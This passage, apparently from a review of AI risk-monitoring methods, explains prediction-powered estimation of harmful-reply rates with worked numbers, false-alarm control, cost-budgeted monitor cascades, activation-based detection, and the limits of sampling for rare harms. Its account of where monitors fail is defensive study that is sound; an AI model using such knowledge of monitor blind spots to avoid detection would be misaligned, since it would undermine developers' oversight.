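Complete logs are of limited use if nobody can read them all. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, review several recent methods for tracking risk continuously. One is prediction-powered risk monitoring, by Zhang and colleagues, which combines a small number of true labels with many synthetic ones. In a simple version, an automatic grader labels every reply and people check a random sample:

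estimated rate = grader's rate on all replies + (people's rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose the grader flags 2% of 100,000 replies. In a sample of 1,000, it flags 20, while people judge 35 to be harmful. Adding this difference of 1.5 percentage points to the grader's 2% gives an estimated rate of 3.5%. If the people and the grader disagreed about 19 of the 1,000 replies, the 95% lower bound on the true rate is 2.8%. With the people's labels alone, it would be 2.5%. A developer who had decided to raise an alarm once it was confident that the rate exceeded 2.7% would therefore raise it using the combined method, but not using the people's labels alone.

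A monitor that runs continuously also has to avoid false alarms. If a developer calculated a 95% bound from new data every day, and the true rate was exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Zhang and colleagues use bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them. This requires a wider margin of error, so their lower bound in this example would be below 2.8%.

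An alarm can use a lower bound on the rate, but a monitor may raise no alarm just because it has too few labels. Confirming a conservative estimate therefore requires an upper bound. In the example, the 95% upper bound is 4.2%, so these data could not confirm an estimate before release that the rate would be at most 4%.

Other methods make checking cheaper or faster. Hua and colleagues work out how to combine several monitors while keeping the average cost within a budget. If a cheap check costs 1 unit per reply and a thorough one costs 50, running the thorough check on only the most suspicious 2% of replies brings the average cost to 2 units, compared with 51 for running both checks on every reply. PlugGuard reads a language model's internal activity while the model writes, so it can detect a risk before the reply is complete.

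Banerjee and Raju's proposal, CENTRY, compares a system's behavior with a statistical model's predictions and uses the differences to infer whether the system's data, hardware or software has become riskier. It does not observe harm directly, and its mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions. A use that has been harmful since the first day, such as the dating apps, might not show up as a change.

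These methods work best for harms that a person can recognise in a reply and that are common enough to appear in a sample, such as false statements or abusive language. Rarer harms would seldom appear in a random sample of 1,000 replies. Labelling the most suspicious replies instead can find some of them, but it misses harmful replies that don't look suspicious. To detect fraud or illness that follows a harmless-looking conversation, the developer needs outside data, such as banks' fraud reports or hospital records, and a lawful way to match it to its logs.
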